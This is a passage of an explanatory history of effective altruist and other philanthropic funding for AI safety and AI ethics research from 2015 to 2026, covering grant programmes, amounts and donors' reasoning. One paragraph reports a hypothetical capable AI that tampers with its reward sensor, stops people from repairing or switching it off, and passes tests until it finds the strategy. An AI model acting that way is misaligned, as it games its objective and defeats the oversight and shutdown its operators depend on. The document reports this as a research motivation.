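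More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, including leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Its central demand, as the Future of Life Institute put it, was that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Few engineers would object to that, so it is hard to know what the signatories meant by signing. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many of them thought loss of control was worth studying.

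Musk promised FLI $10 million in response to the signatures. FLI then invited researchers to apply for a first round of about $6 million. About 300 applied, requesting $105 million in total, more than seventeen times what was available.

Open Philanthropy had named AI risk as a priority within its work on global catastrophes that March. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), staff read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and concluded that FLI would have to turn away good proposals. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. They attended the review panel's meeting in late June and settled on a grant of $1,186,000.

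Part of the reason was that Musk gave his $6 million on the condition that FLI spend it in three equal yearly parts, but many applicants wanted money for only one or two years. Funding any of those projects would have left FLI with too little of Musk's money in the first year and some left over in the third. The extra grant let FLI support shorter projects. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the additional projects would otherwise have received money from this round, though some might have found it elsewhere.

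On 1 July FLI announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Its press release, reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), described the programme as the first of its kind. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI, compared AI to a nuclear power station, where one engineer might make the reactor more efficient while a safety engineer makes sure that it doesn't blow up. He said most of the money in AI was going to the first kind of work.

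Open Philanthropy's first AI grant was the one to FLI. *Future of Life Institute*, the grant record published by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the award to August 2015. Accounts of the field often say that Open Philanthropy's AI grants began in 2016, which is when it made AI one of its main priorities and started to give much more. The earlier date does little to support the claim that EA money began the separation, because fairness researchers had held their first workshop eight months before the award.

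### How much of the money was EA money?

The round had only two funders. Musk gave $6 million and Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, so EA money made up 16.5 percent of the total.

Other ways of counting give a similar answer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has variously put the total at $6.5 million, about $7 million and $7.1 million, while the 37 amounts in its annual report add up to $6,704,830. Open Philanthropy's grant is 17.7 percent of that sum. Counting Tallinn as an EA donor and adding the Puerto Rico conference, which cost at most about $145,000, would bring the share to 18 percent. The share falls to 10.6 percent if we count all of Musk's $10 million, as FLI does in the title *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

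Effective altruists had more influence on the programme than these percentages suggest. Open Philanthropy disclosed many of the connections. Dewey was a research fellow at FHI and a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the grant decision. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two of the proposals. A former director of MIRI, which also submitted two proposals, worked for GiveWell, and MIRI's director at the time shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

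Several of these applicants did well. The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. Bostrom, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality (a group close to MIRI that teaches reasoning skills) together received just over $2 million, or 30 percent of the total. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favouring either the existing safety groups or mainstream academics.

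Most of the other 70 percent went to universities. Open Philanthropy valued the programme largely because it was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety. Before 2015, a computer scientist who wanted to study the subject had only a few small institutes to approach. Afterwards there were funded projects at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, among others. If the grants affected the split between the two fields at all, they probably narrowed it, since they moved some AI safety research into the kind of department where many fairness researchers already worked.

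### What the 37 teams studied

Many of the projects were about getting machines to do what people intend. Russell's team at Berkeley, which received $342,727, wanted an AI system to work out people's goals by watching what they do. This is difficult because people often fail to get what they want. According to the project's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a machine should not conclude that nobody cares about curing cancer just because nobody has done it. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on the similar problem of inferring the preferences of people who procrastinate and act on impulse. MIRI's $250,000 was partly for simple mathematical models of a machine that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals.

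Another group of projects dealt with reliability. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how a system could detect that it is in a situation its designers had not imagined, and then act cautiously or request human help. Percy Liang at Stanford looked for ways to detect when a program's assumptions no longer hold. Such work could be useful for the software of 2015 as well as for far more powerful systems.

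FLI also paid for research on subjects that people in AI ethics care about:

| Subject | Leader | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that explain their choices | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 |
| Trading programs and the stability of markets | Michael Wellman, Michigan | $200,000 |
| Human control over autonomous weapons | Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 |
| A code of ethics for AI research | Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | $125,000 |
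| Liability for harm done by autonomous machines | Peter Asaro, The New School | $116,974 |
| Taxes and subsidies as the economy automates | Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 |
| A one-day meeting on AI and jobs | Moshe Vardi, Rice | $69,000 |

These seven grants add up to about $924,000, or 14 percent of the total. Veloso's project comes closest to the concerns of FAT/ML, which had "transparency" in its name. But she wanted people who use robots to be able to ask why a robot had acted as it did, and to correct it. The FAT/ML researchers were more interested in people who had to live with a system's decisions without ever having chosen to use it.

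None of the projects appears to have dealt with discrimination. In the summaries that FLI published for 34 of them, "bias" refers to errors in human thinking. The Center for Applied Rationality, for instance, planned a workshop to help 45 AI students overcome such errors. The three projects without summaries were Roff's on weapons, one on proving that AI-controlled physical systems behave correctly, and one on ethical principles for systems that make collective decisions.

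One of the programme's security projects came close to fairness research. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne studied how dishonest users can trick software that learns from data, and how to protect the software from them. His examples included online advertising and credit. Fairness researchers had already found discrimination in online advertising and tested their methods on credit records, but their aim was to protect people from such software.

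### Why was discrimination missing?

The research priorities that FLI attached to its call for proposals are part of the explanation. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, begin with short-term problems, including unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the choices a self-driving car must make in an accident. They mention race and gender once, when they write that automation may increase inequality and that the gap "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". That passage is about who loses when machines take over jobs, and does not cover a program that rejects a Black applicant whom it would have accepted if she were white.

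*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, FLI's longer list of questions for applicants, repeats the sentence about race, class and gender. It also lists fairness, along with compassion, generosity and mercy, as an example of an ethical value in a question about how to build ethics into a very capable machine.

A preference for distant problems cannot fully explain the gap, because these documents cover so many near-term ones. Nothing the writers said suggests they were hostile to fairness research. They called their examples incomplete, and the longer list invited applicants to suggest topics that FLI had not thought of. The most likely explanation is that they did not think of fairness. FAT/ML had met for the first time only a month earlier, and ProPublica's article on court software was more than a year away. The subject was hardly obscure, though, since the White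 House had warned about discrimination by automated systems in May 2014.

The later version of the priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) still has nothing on discriminatory decisions. The three researchers added a reply to critics, in which they rejected the accusation that their agenda was "anti-AI". They did not address the charge that they were neglecting present harms, which later became the standard complaint from AI ethics.

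The rules of the competition may also have discouraged fairness researchers. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, and accepted projects on near-term problems if they were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions. It also warned that a proposal suited to the National Science Foundation would generally not suit FLI, because it wanted to pay for research that could not get funding elsewhere. Someone who studied bias in lending could reasonably have read both rules as advice to apply elsewhere. FLI announced the rules in January, months before Open Philanthropy promised any money, so Open Philanthropy's grant cannot have caused them. The rejected proposals are confidential, so it is not known whether any fairness researchers applied anyway.

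At least one grant went to a project to bring separate groups of researchers together. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 for workshops on autonomous machines at the Hastings Center, a research institute for bioethics. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, people working on different parts of the problem were often unaware of each other and duplicated research. Wallach's first workshop brought 25 of them together in April 2016. That July, two of the other grant holders, Asaro and Veloso, took part in AI Now, a symposium in New York on the social and economic effects of AI.

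## What did Open Philanthropy fund from 2016, and why not fairness?

On 6 May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published two posts explaining why it would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. The posts predate almost all of its AI grants, so they are good evidence of what the largest EA donor intended to fund, rather than how it later explained its choices.

Karnofsky wanted to place a larger "bet" on AI than on any other cause, but at first he meant mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He was not sure Open Philanthropy would find any very large grants to make in 2016.

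### The case for AI

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A cause is important if it affects many people deeply, neglected if few others fund it, and tractable if more money would plausibly achieve something. In Open Philanthropy's main post, Karnofsky rated AI risk as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

The rating for importance depended on the idea of "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since people could argue forever about what meets that description, he added a more detailed test. AI would probably qualify if it could do any of these things:

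- carry out, without human help, all the scientific work behind a technology that causes such a change
- do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016, at a similar cost
- drive the change directly, for example through very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons

Such a system would not have to be conscious, or as good as people at everything. The test also covers jobs and surveillance, which people in AI ethics study, if the effects are big enough.

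In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent. The best survey he could find had asked leading researchers when there would be a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human professions. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean answer was 2034. But he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, young AI researchers and close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

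Karnofsky used expected value to argue that a 10 percent chance could justify putting AI ahead of problems that already exist. Expected value is how much something would matter multiplied by how likely it is, so a donor who thinks AI has one chance in ten of mattering this much should divide the stakes by ten before comparing it with other causes. Karnofsky believed the stakes were so far above those of any issue in US policy that AI would still rank higher. On this reasoning, an enormous but unlikely harm can take priority over a moderate harm that is certain to happen.

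Karnofsky called the cause neglected because most AI researchers were not working on the risks of AI. The few organisations working on them had close ties to effective altruism and "fairly little intersection" with mainstream AI research. Elon Musk, who had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants, was now putting his effort into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale.

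Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and research done in 2016 could easily turn out to be useless. He changed his mind partly because researchers had shown him specific technical problems to work on. One concerned programs that learn to play Atari games by maximising their score. A much more capable system, acting in the real world, might discover that it could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and then stopping anyone from repairing it or switching it off. The system might pass every test beforehand, because it would find this strategy only once it was clever enough and had seen enough of the world. Karnofsky thought that even if nobody solved such problems soon, paying people to try would produce experts who might be needed later.

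### Where did discrimination rank?

Karnofsky prioritised two kinds of risk, misuse and accidents. Misuse meant a government, terrorist group or other organisation using very powerful AI to seize or abuse power. Accidents meant a capable system pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. He thought catastrophic accidents were fairly unlikely, but likely enough to matter a great deal.

Open Philanthropy gave lower priority to the economic effects of automation. It was "tentatively less likely" to work on the risk that AI would worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. Karnofsky expected this damage to be less extreme and to come gradually, so society would have time to respond. He also considered the subject "somewhat less neglected". He separately mentioned surveillance, warfare and policing as areas that AI could change even if it never became transformative. His remark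 about policing concerned robots, not programs that predict crime.

The main post does not mention discrimination or discuss fairness or biased decisions, although Karnofsky could have raised them in connection with inequality or policing. He wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to existing AI systems, which he thought "currently pose few risks and do significant good". Seventeen days later, ProPublica published "Machine Bias", its investigation of COMPAS, court software that had wrongly rated some defendants in Florida as likely to reoffend.

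Perhaps Karnofsky did not think of such software as AI. A program that scores defendants from their records and answers has little in common with the systems he described. But fairness researchers also studied advertising and machine learning in general, and the White House had been warning about discrimination by automated systems since 2014, so someone who spent months surveying the field could have come across the subject.

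Karnofsky's criteria suggest a better explanation. In 2016 fairness research was arguably neglected, since it was small and had no rich patron, and it was tractable, since researchers could test real programs and measure the result. But it would have done badly on importance as he used the word, because no one was suggesting that biased court scores could cause a global catastrophe. He said the AI programme would probably focus on the risks with "the very highest stakes", which ruled out most of AI ethics before anyone compared particular projects.

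Karnofsky did not criticise fairness researchers or tell grantees to avoid them. He left room for grants on AI issues outside his main concerns, and suggested that near-term questions about surveillance and drones could be a starting point for thinking about worse kinds of misuse. In June 2016 his three advisers and three other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's best-known papers, and he added a link to it in his post. They listed fairness among several related problems that other people were studying, and expected useful overlap with their own. So at least some people in the donor's immediate circle knew about fairness research and thought well of it, but regarded it as a different subject.

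Karnofsky disagreed with many people in AI ethics about regulation. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, for instance by slowing useful research or driving it abroad. He was also interested in funding experts who would argue against regulation for the foreseeable future, if their analysis led them there. Barocas and Selbst, in contrast, were already asking how discrimination law should change to deal with data mining. The disagreement came from different views of what existing systems were doing to people, and it would have existed even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant.

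The people Karnofsky consulted may have made the omission more likely. That spring Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers it did not already know well to talk, and 25 agreed. It especially looked for sceptics, though a few prominent researchers it expected to be very sceptical declined. This was a serious effort to hear objections, but mainly from researchers who thought the danger of advanced AI was exaggerated. Someone could agree with Karnofsky about that danger and still think he had overlooked another one. Karnofsky himself worried that his friends and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber".

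### The largest grants

Open Philanthropy made a large grant within four months. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under Stuart Russell, who had already received money from the 2015 programme. The centre's announcement is dated 29 August. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, puts Open Philanthropy's total funding for AI risk at about $7.5 million by early October. Russell's centre accounted for nearly three quarters of that total.

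The grant's stated purpose matters more here than its size. Open Philanthropy hoped that an academic centre would help to establish AI safety research "as a field" and make it easier for researchers to learn about it. This is direct evidence that EA money was meant to build a field. But the centre was to be in a large computer science department, close to researchers in many other specialities, which does not sound like a plan to isolate safety researchers.

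| Award | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Part of a programme of 37 research grants |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of an academic centre |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | Launch of a policy research centre |
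| 2019 to 2022 | Open Phil AI Fellowship, four yearly classes | $7,465,000 in total | Support for doctoral students |
| 2026 | Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research |

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it received its grant, and Karnofsky joined its board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of that decade went to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies how new technologies affect national security and advises policymakers. Open Philanthropy made the award in January 2019 and Georgetown announced it at the end of February, but the grant is easy to misdate as 2018 because Open Philanthropy reported it in a review of that year's progress.

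Both recipients fit poorly with the idea that AI safety was a closed world. OpenAI was a general AI laboratory that also employed safety researchers, and CSET hired people who knew about China, computer chips and defence. If these grants drew AI safety away from AI ethics, they probably did so by bringing it closer to industry and the national security establishment, which many people in AI ethics distrusted.

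The fellowship, which supported promising doctoral students in machine learning, is closer to what people usually mean when they say that money built a separate field. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $2,325,000 for the class of 2019, $2.3 million for 2020, $1 million for 2021 and $1,840,000 for 2022. A student with such a fellowship depends less on a supervisor's grants and is freer to choose an unusual topic.

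Small grants could also have large effects years later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford were running as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, trains people for careers in AI safety. It had five fellows in its first class, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Most would not have appeared in data on the two fields until well after 2019, so the early grants could have contributed to a gap that widened only in the 2020s.

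The same letter credits the donor with having "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. That is a fair description of the field's size but a misleading one of its origins, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was by then fifteen years old.

### How much did it give each year?

No single series of figures runs from 2015 to 2026. People who add up the grants disagree about what belongs in "AI safety", and the donor itself has changed how it groups its programmes. These are the most useful totals:

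| Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | The grant to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2016, to early October | About $6.3 million | All grants for AI risk |
| 2017 to 2023 | About $336 million | AI safety grants in the public database |
| 2023 alone | About $46 million | AI safety grants in the public database |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
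| 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

The 2016 figure is the $7.5 million total minus the 2015 grant. The 2017 to 2023 figures come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong post that analyses several funders' grant databases. The last three come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

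Much of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from a change in what is counted. The LessWrong post puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $63.6 million in 2024, a rise of a little over a third. The donor's own figure of $168 million covers more kinds of work. For technical research alone, Coefficient Giving reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a total of $400 million for 2025, based on 226 public grants from two of the donor's funds.

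By any count, the money has grown enormously. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes pandemics, date from 2026. Its largest grant ever for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That is about 29 times what Russell's centre received ten years earlier.

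The early grants were small beside these sums. EA donors have spent most of their AI money since 2024. By then the two fields had long had separate conferences, and the quarrel over the pause letter was already a year old. The recent money may have deepened the separation or increased the resentment, but it cannot have started either.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023 averaged about $1.67 million, but the median was only $257,000, because a few very large grants pulled up the average. OpenAI and CSET together received $85 million, a quarter of the $336 million total. Any estimate of how much money reached young safety researchers before 2023 should exclude at least that $85 million.

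### Other effective altruist donors

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund grew fastest and lasted the shortest time. It began in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave about $20 million to AI safety by June and about $32 million by August. The estimate leaves out grants made after 1 August because recipients had to return many of them during the bankruptcy. By that estimate, the fund gave more than two thirds as much to AI safety in roughly six months as Open Philanthropy did in all of 2023.

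The Survival and Flourishing Fund has lasted longer. Jaan Tallinn provides most of its money, so whether it counts as EA money depends on whether he counts as an EA donor. Between its start in 2019 and the end of 2023, it gave about $53 million to AI safety, including about $30 million in 2023. It gave $13.2 million in 2024, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its 2025 grants at $35 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes much smaller grants. Its median award for AI safety was about $25,000, enough to support one person for a few months while they learned the subject or tried a project. It gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023 and $4 million in 2024. Its effect on individual careers may have been large for its budget, since a small grant can determine whether a recent graduate tries AI safety or takes another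 job.

Adding these figures together would count some money twice, since about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, for example, came from Open Philanthropy. Other donors have become large only recently. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. For most of the period since 2016, "EA money" for AI safety has mainly meant money from Open Philanthropy.

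### Did any of the money reach fairness researchers?

The totals cannot settle this because they depend on what is counted as AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately leaves out spending on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market, so even a large EA grant for fairness research would not change its figures.

Open Philanthropy's own categories can also mislead. It lists four further grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2017 and 2020, worth $626,000, under "Global Catastrophic Risks" rather than AI. Similarly, money for studying court software might have come from its criminal justice programme, which aimed to reduce the number of people in American prisons. That programme was active before Karnofsky's posts. In February 2016 Open Philanthropy announced its support for the launch of the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which campaigns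 for changes to state sentencing and prison policy.

Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme spent heavily on an American injustice that falls hardest on Black people, which weakens the idea that the funder ignored discrimination because it cared only about the end of the world. But its prison staff were looking for ways to cut imprisonment, and its AI staff for ways to prevent catastrophe. Biased software in the courts was a minor concern for both groups, and large organisations often miss such problems without anyone deciding to ignore them.

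Some EA money reached people who worked on fairness, through the AI fellowship. Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, both doctoral students at Berkeley, were among the eight fellows of 2019. A year earlier they had published "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" with Moritz Hardt, who co-founded FAT/ML, and two others. The paper showed that a lending rule meant to treat two groups fairly can hurt the group it is supposed to help. If a bank approves more people who then fail to repay, their credit scores fall and they end up worse off than if the bank had turned them down. Open Philanthropy did not fund the paper, but it later chose to support Liu and Simchowitz, and Liu presented further work on fairness at FAT* in January 2020.

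Another fellow from 2019, Pratyusha Kalluri of Stanford, became a well-known critic of the AI industry. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Kalluri argued that asking whether AI is good or fair is less useful than asking how it shifts power, a position highly typical of AI ethics. The fellowships were awards to talented students, not a programme for fairness research, and were very small compared with the grants to OpenAI or CSET. But they show that working on fairness did not disqualify someone from EA funding.

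Open Philanthropy also put $5 million into a National Science Foundation programme on the safety of systems that use machine learning, which offered $20 million over 2023 and 2024. The Foundation asked for proposals on ways to detect unexpected behaviour and examine the internal logic of trained models. Such methods could help explain why a program rejects certain applicants, though the call was about safety in unfamiliar and dangerous conditions. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had told applicants that a proposal suited to the Foundation would generally not suit its own programme, but by 2023 the Foundation and Open Philanthropy, an EA donor, were paying for the same research.

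The donor's rules for policy work are stricter. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reproduces a Coefficient Giving call for proposals on AI governance. The call lists governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI" among the subjects the donor was not looking for. A proposal to audit hiring software for racial bias would almost certainly fail that test. The rule would exclude a project on copyright for the same reason, so it does not single out fairness. But it makes little practical difference to a researcher seeking money whether a donor dislikes the subject or considers it too small.

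In 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a programme with a somewhat wider scope. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially the risks and benefits for people in poorer countries. The donor expected to spend between $10 million and $30 million, at most 3 percent of the billion dollars it planned to commit to AI safety that year. It wanted research and policy work, not new AI tools. The title still refers to "transformative AI", so the programme is still framed around Karnofsky's term from 2016. But applicants no longer have to argue that a harm could become a global catastrophe, which had been the main obstacle for most people in AI ethics.

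## Who paid for AI Now and the fairness conference?

In the summer of 2016, while Open Philanthropy was preparing its first large grant for AI safety, people in AI ethics began building lasting institutions with money from other donors. By February 2018 they had a research institute at New York University, a $27 million fund and a peer-reviewed conference.

### The AI Now symposium

On 7 July 2016 the White House and New York University's Information Law Institute held a free public symposium called "AI Now". Its subtitle limited the subject to the social and economic implications of AI "in the Near-Term". The chairs were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research Group. According to NYU School of Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the speakers concentrated on decisions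 people would face in the next five to ten years about social inequality, health, labour and ethics. They discussed whether people consent to the use of their data, and what should happen to footage from police body cameras. Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present".

The White House had already helped to host meetings on AI in Seattle, Washington, D.C., and Pittsburgh. GeekWire reported that New York's deputy mayor for housing, Alicia Glen, told the audience that AI could promote equality but could also discriminate, whether or not anyone meant it to. Ed Felten, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, attended as the White House's deputy chief technology officer.

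"Near-term" makes sense only as a contrast with something further off. By July 2016 Bostrom's book and the Future of Life Institute's open letter had made the long-term dangers of AI a familiar topic, and Crawford had already complained in print about the attention they received. But Open Philanthropy had given at most about $2 million for AI risk by then, more than half of it through the Future of Life Institute. The chairs may well have been reacting to ideas and publicity, but they can hardly have been reacting to large grants, because nobody had made any yet. They also did not keep safety researchers out, since two of the Future of Life Institute's grantees took part.

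### The AI Now Institute

Crawford and Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University on 15 November 2017. Both joined the engineering school's faculty and kept their roles at Microsoft and Google. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* calls it the first AI research institute founded and led by women. Six of the university's schools supported the institute, and the American Civil Liberties Union agreed to help the founders understand which communities AI affected most.

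Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, told readers of the news site Quartz that there was almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society. This overlooked nine years of papers on fairness and four FAT/ML workshops. But the founders did have unusually big plans, and hoped to hire somewhat fewer than 100 researchers. The Quartz article lists four themes for their work:

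- bias and inclusion, such as how bad data can put people at a disadvantage
- labour and automation, such as who fails to get a job when software does the choosing
- rights and liberties, such as how a government's use of AI changes its dealings with citizens
- safety and critical infrastructure, such as how to make decisions about health care safely and without bias

The founders of AI Now also used the word "safety" for failures of systems already in use. In a press release the month before the launch, the AI Now Institute (2017) cited a program for sorting pneumonia patients that missed a major risk factor for severe complications. Some AI safety researchers would have recognised the problem. Tom Dietterich, for instance, had one of the 2015 grants for work on unforeseen situations.

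The release accompanied a report that Barocas and Selbst edited, so the institute and the fairness workshops drew on some of the same people. The report recommended that courts, schools, hospitals and welfare agencies replace "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, with ones that can be tested or audited.

Both founders had views on why the subject had received so little attention. Whittaker said in the release that when people talk about the risks of AI, "there is a tendency to focus on the distant future". Crawford's complaint was about the technology industry. She told Quartz that so much money and effort had gone into speeding up AI that less had gone into its social and ethical side. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million that March, but neither founder mentioned effective altruist donors. Their silence is weak evidence, since people launching an institute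 have good reasons to be polite, but Whittaker did criticise the focus on the distant future without saying who was paying for it.

AI Now's early money came mostly from foundations interested in civil rights and technology. The MacArthur Foundation supported the 2017 report. The Ford Foundation approved $250,000 in October 2017 for a staff member to guide research on AI and civil rights, and gave another $250,000 in August 2019 for policy research. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Now Institute* lists $1.5 million in 2017 from Luminate, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The entry lists that grant twice, which is probably a duplication, but the total could be $3 million.

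Technology companies also funded AI Now. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy funding, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind as past funders. DeepMind's founders had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2015, and one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, joined AI Now's advisory board. He sat alongside Cynthia Dwork, who had co-written "Fairness Through Awareness", and Sherrilyn Ifill, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation. So a leading AI company with a strong interest in long-term safety was then also helping to pay for AI ethics. AI Now has been independent since mid-2022 and no longer accepts money from companies.

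### The $27 million fund

The largest early source of money for AI ethics was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which several donors announced on 10 January 2017. Omidyar Network (2017), the philanthropic investment firm of Pierre and Pam Omidyar, committed $10 million. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, added another $10 million. The Knight Foundation, founded by two newspaper publishers, gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

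The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and religious leaders, as well as engineers, to help shape AI. They chose Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab to lead the work, and both joined the donors on the board that would distribute the money.

The first awards followed on 10 July, a date that Omidyar Network gives, and the same day as a second AI Now symposium at the Media Lab. They came to $7.6 million, close to the $7 million or so that the Future of Life Institute had given to 37 teams two years earlier. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the two lead centres received $5.9 million, or 78 percent, for work on news and information, criminal justice and self-driving cars. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million:

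| Recipient | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now | New York | Bias, data collection and health care |
| FAT/ML | International | A research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Data & Society | New York | The human labour hidden inside "intelligent" systems |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, England | Making AI systems interpretable |
| Access Now | Brussels | Guidelines for the EU's new data protection law |
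| Digital Asia Hub | Hong Kong | Safe and ethical uses of AI in Asia |
| ITS Rio | Rio de Janeiro | The development of AI in Brazil and Latin America |

These seven grants averaged about $243,000, slightly less than the median of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023. The donors planned no open competition at first, and two members of the board received most of the money, as announced from the start. Both centres had relevant experience. Still, a common complaint about effective altruists is that they are a small group of acquainted people who fund one another, and this also happened in AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had invited anyone to apply in 2015. The ethics fund's donors later held a smaller open call as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, offering $750,000 for early-stage projects, with awards of $75,000 to $200,000 due in 2019.

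The fund's plans did not exclude people who worried about advanced AI. The board intended to appoint Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as one of its expert advisers, according to MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*. Tegmark had co-written the research priorities for the 2015 safety grants. The Cambridge grant was for interpretability, which is also a standard subject in AI safety. The donors often talked about breaking down "silos", by which they meant the separation of computer science from law, policy and the social sciences. They do not seem to have thought of AI ethics and AI safety as two fields that needed to be brought together.

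### FAT* becomes FAccT

The conference in the table took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The organisers called it FAT*, with an asterisk because it combined FAT/ML with workshops on recommendation systems, language technology and auditing algorithms. The conference had accepted 17 papers and expected more than 450 people (FAT* 2018), and it sold out. Ekstrand's *CFP*, the call for papers for the following year, put the 2018 acceptance rate at 25 percent, which implies roughly 70 submissions.

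Much of the leadership came from the earlier workshops. Barocas, who had organised the first one with Hardt, was general chair, and Sorelle Friedler, who had spoken at it, co-chaired the programme committee. One of the two prize-winning papers measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers make it fairer. The other studied software for judging calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

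The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative paid for part of the FAT* conference, as did the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the machine learning software company H2O.ai. The organisers called the contributions "grants and unrestricted gifts". None of the named funders was an effective altruist organisation.

Google's support was awkward for the conference because one of the two keynote speakers was Latanya Sweeney, whose best-known study had found discrimination in Google's advertising system. The organisers of FAT* later explained that sponsorship kept the conference affordable for people from many backgrounds. They also acknowledged that it raised "serious concerns" about the conference's independence and about the respectability sponsors might gain. They adopted a sponsorship policy in response, and the conference's websites for 2022 and 2023 include a page for disclosing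 sources of funding. Worries about funding were already common in AI ethics before effective altruist donors became a target, but at that time they mainly concerned technology companies.

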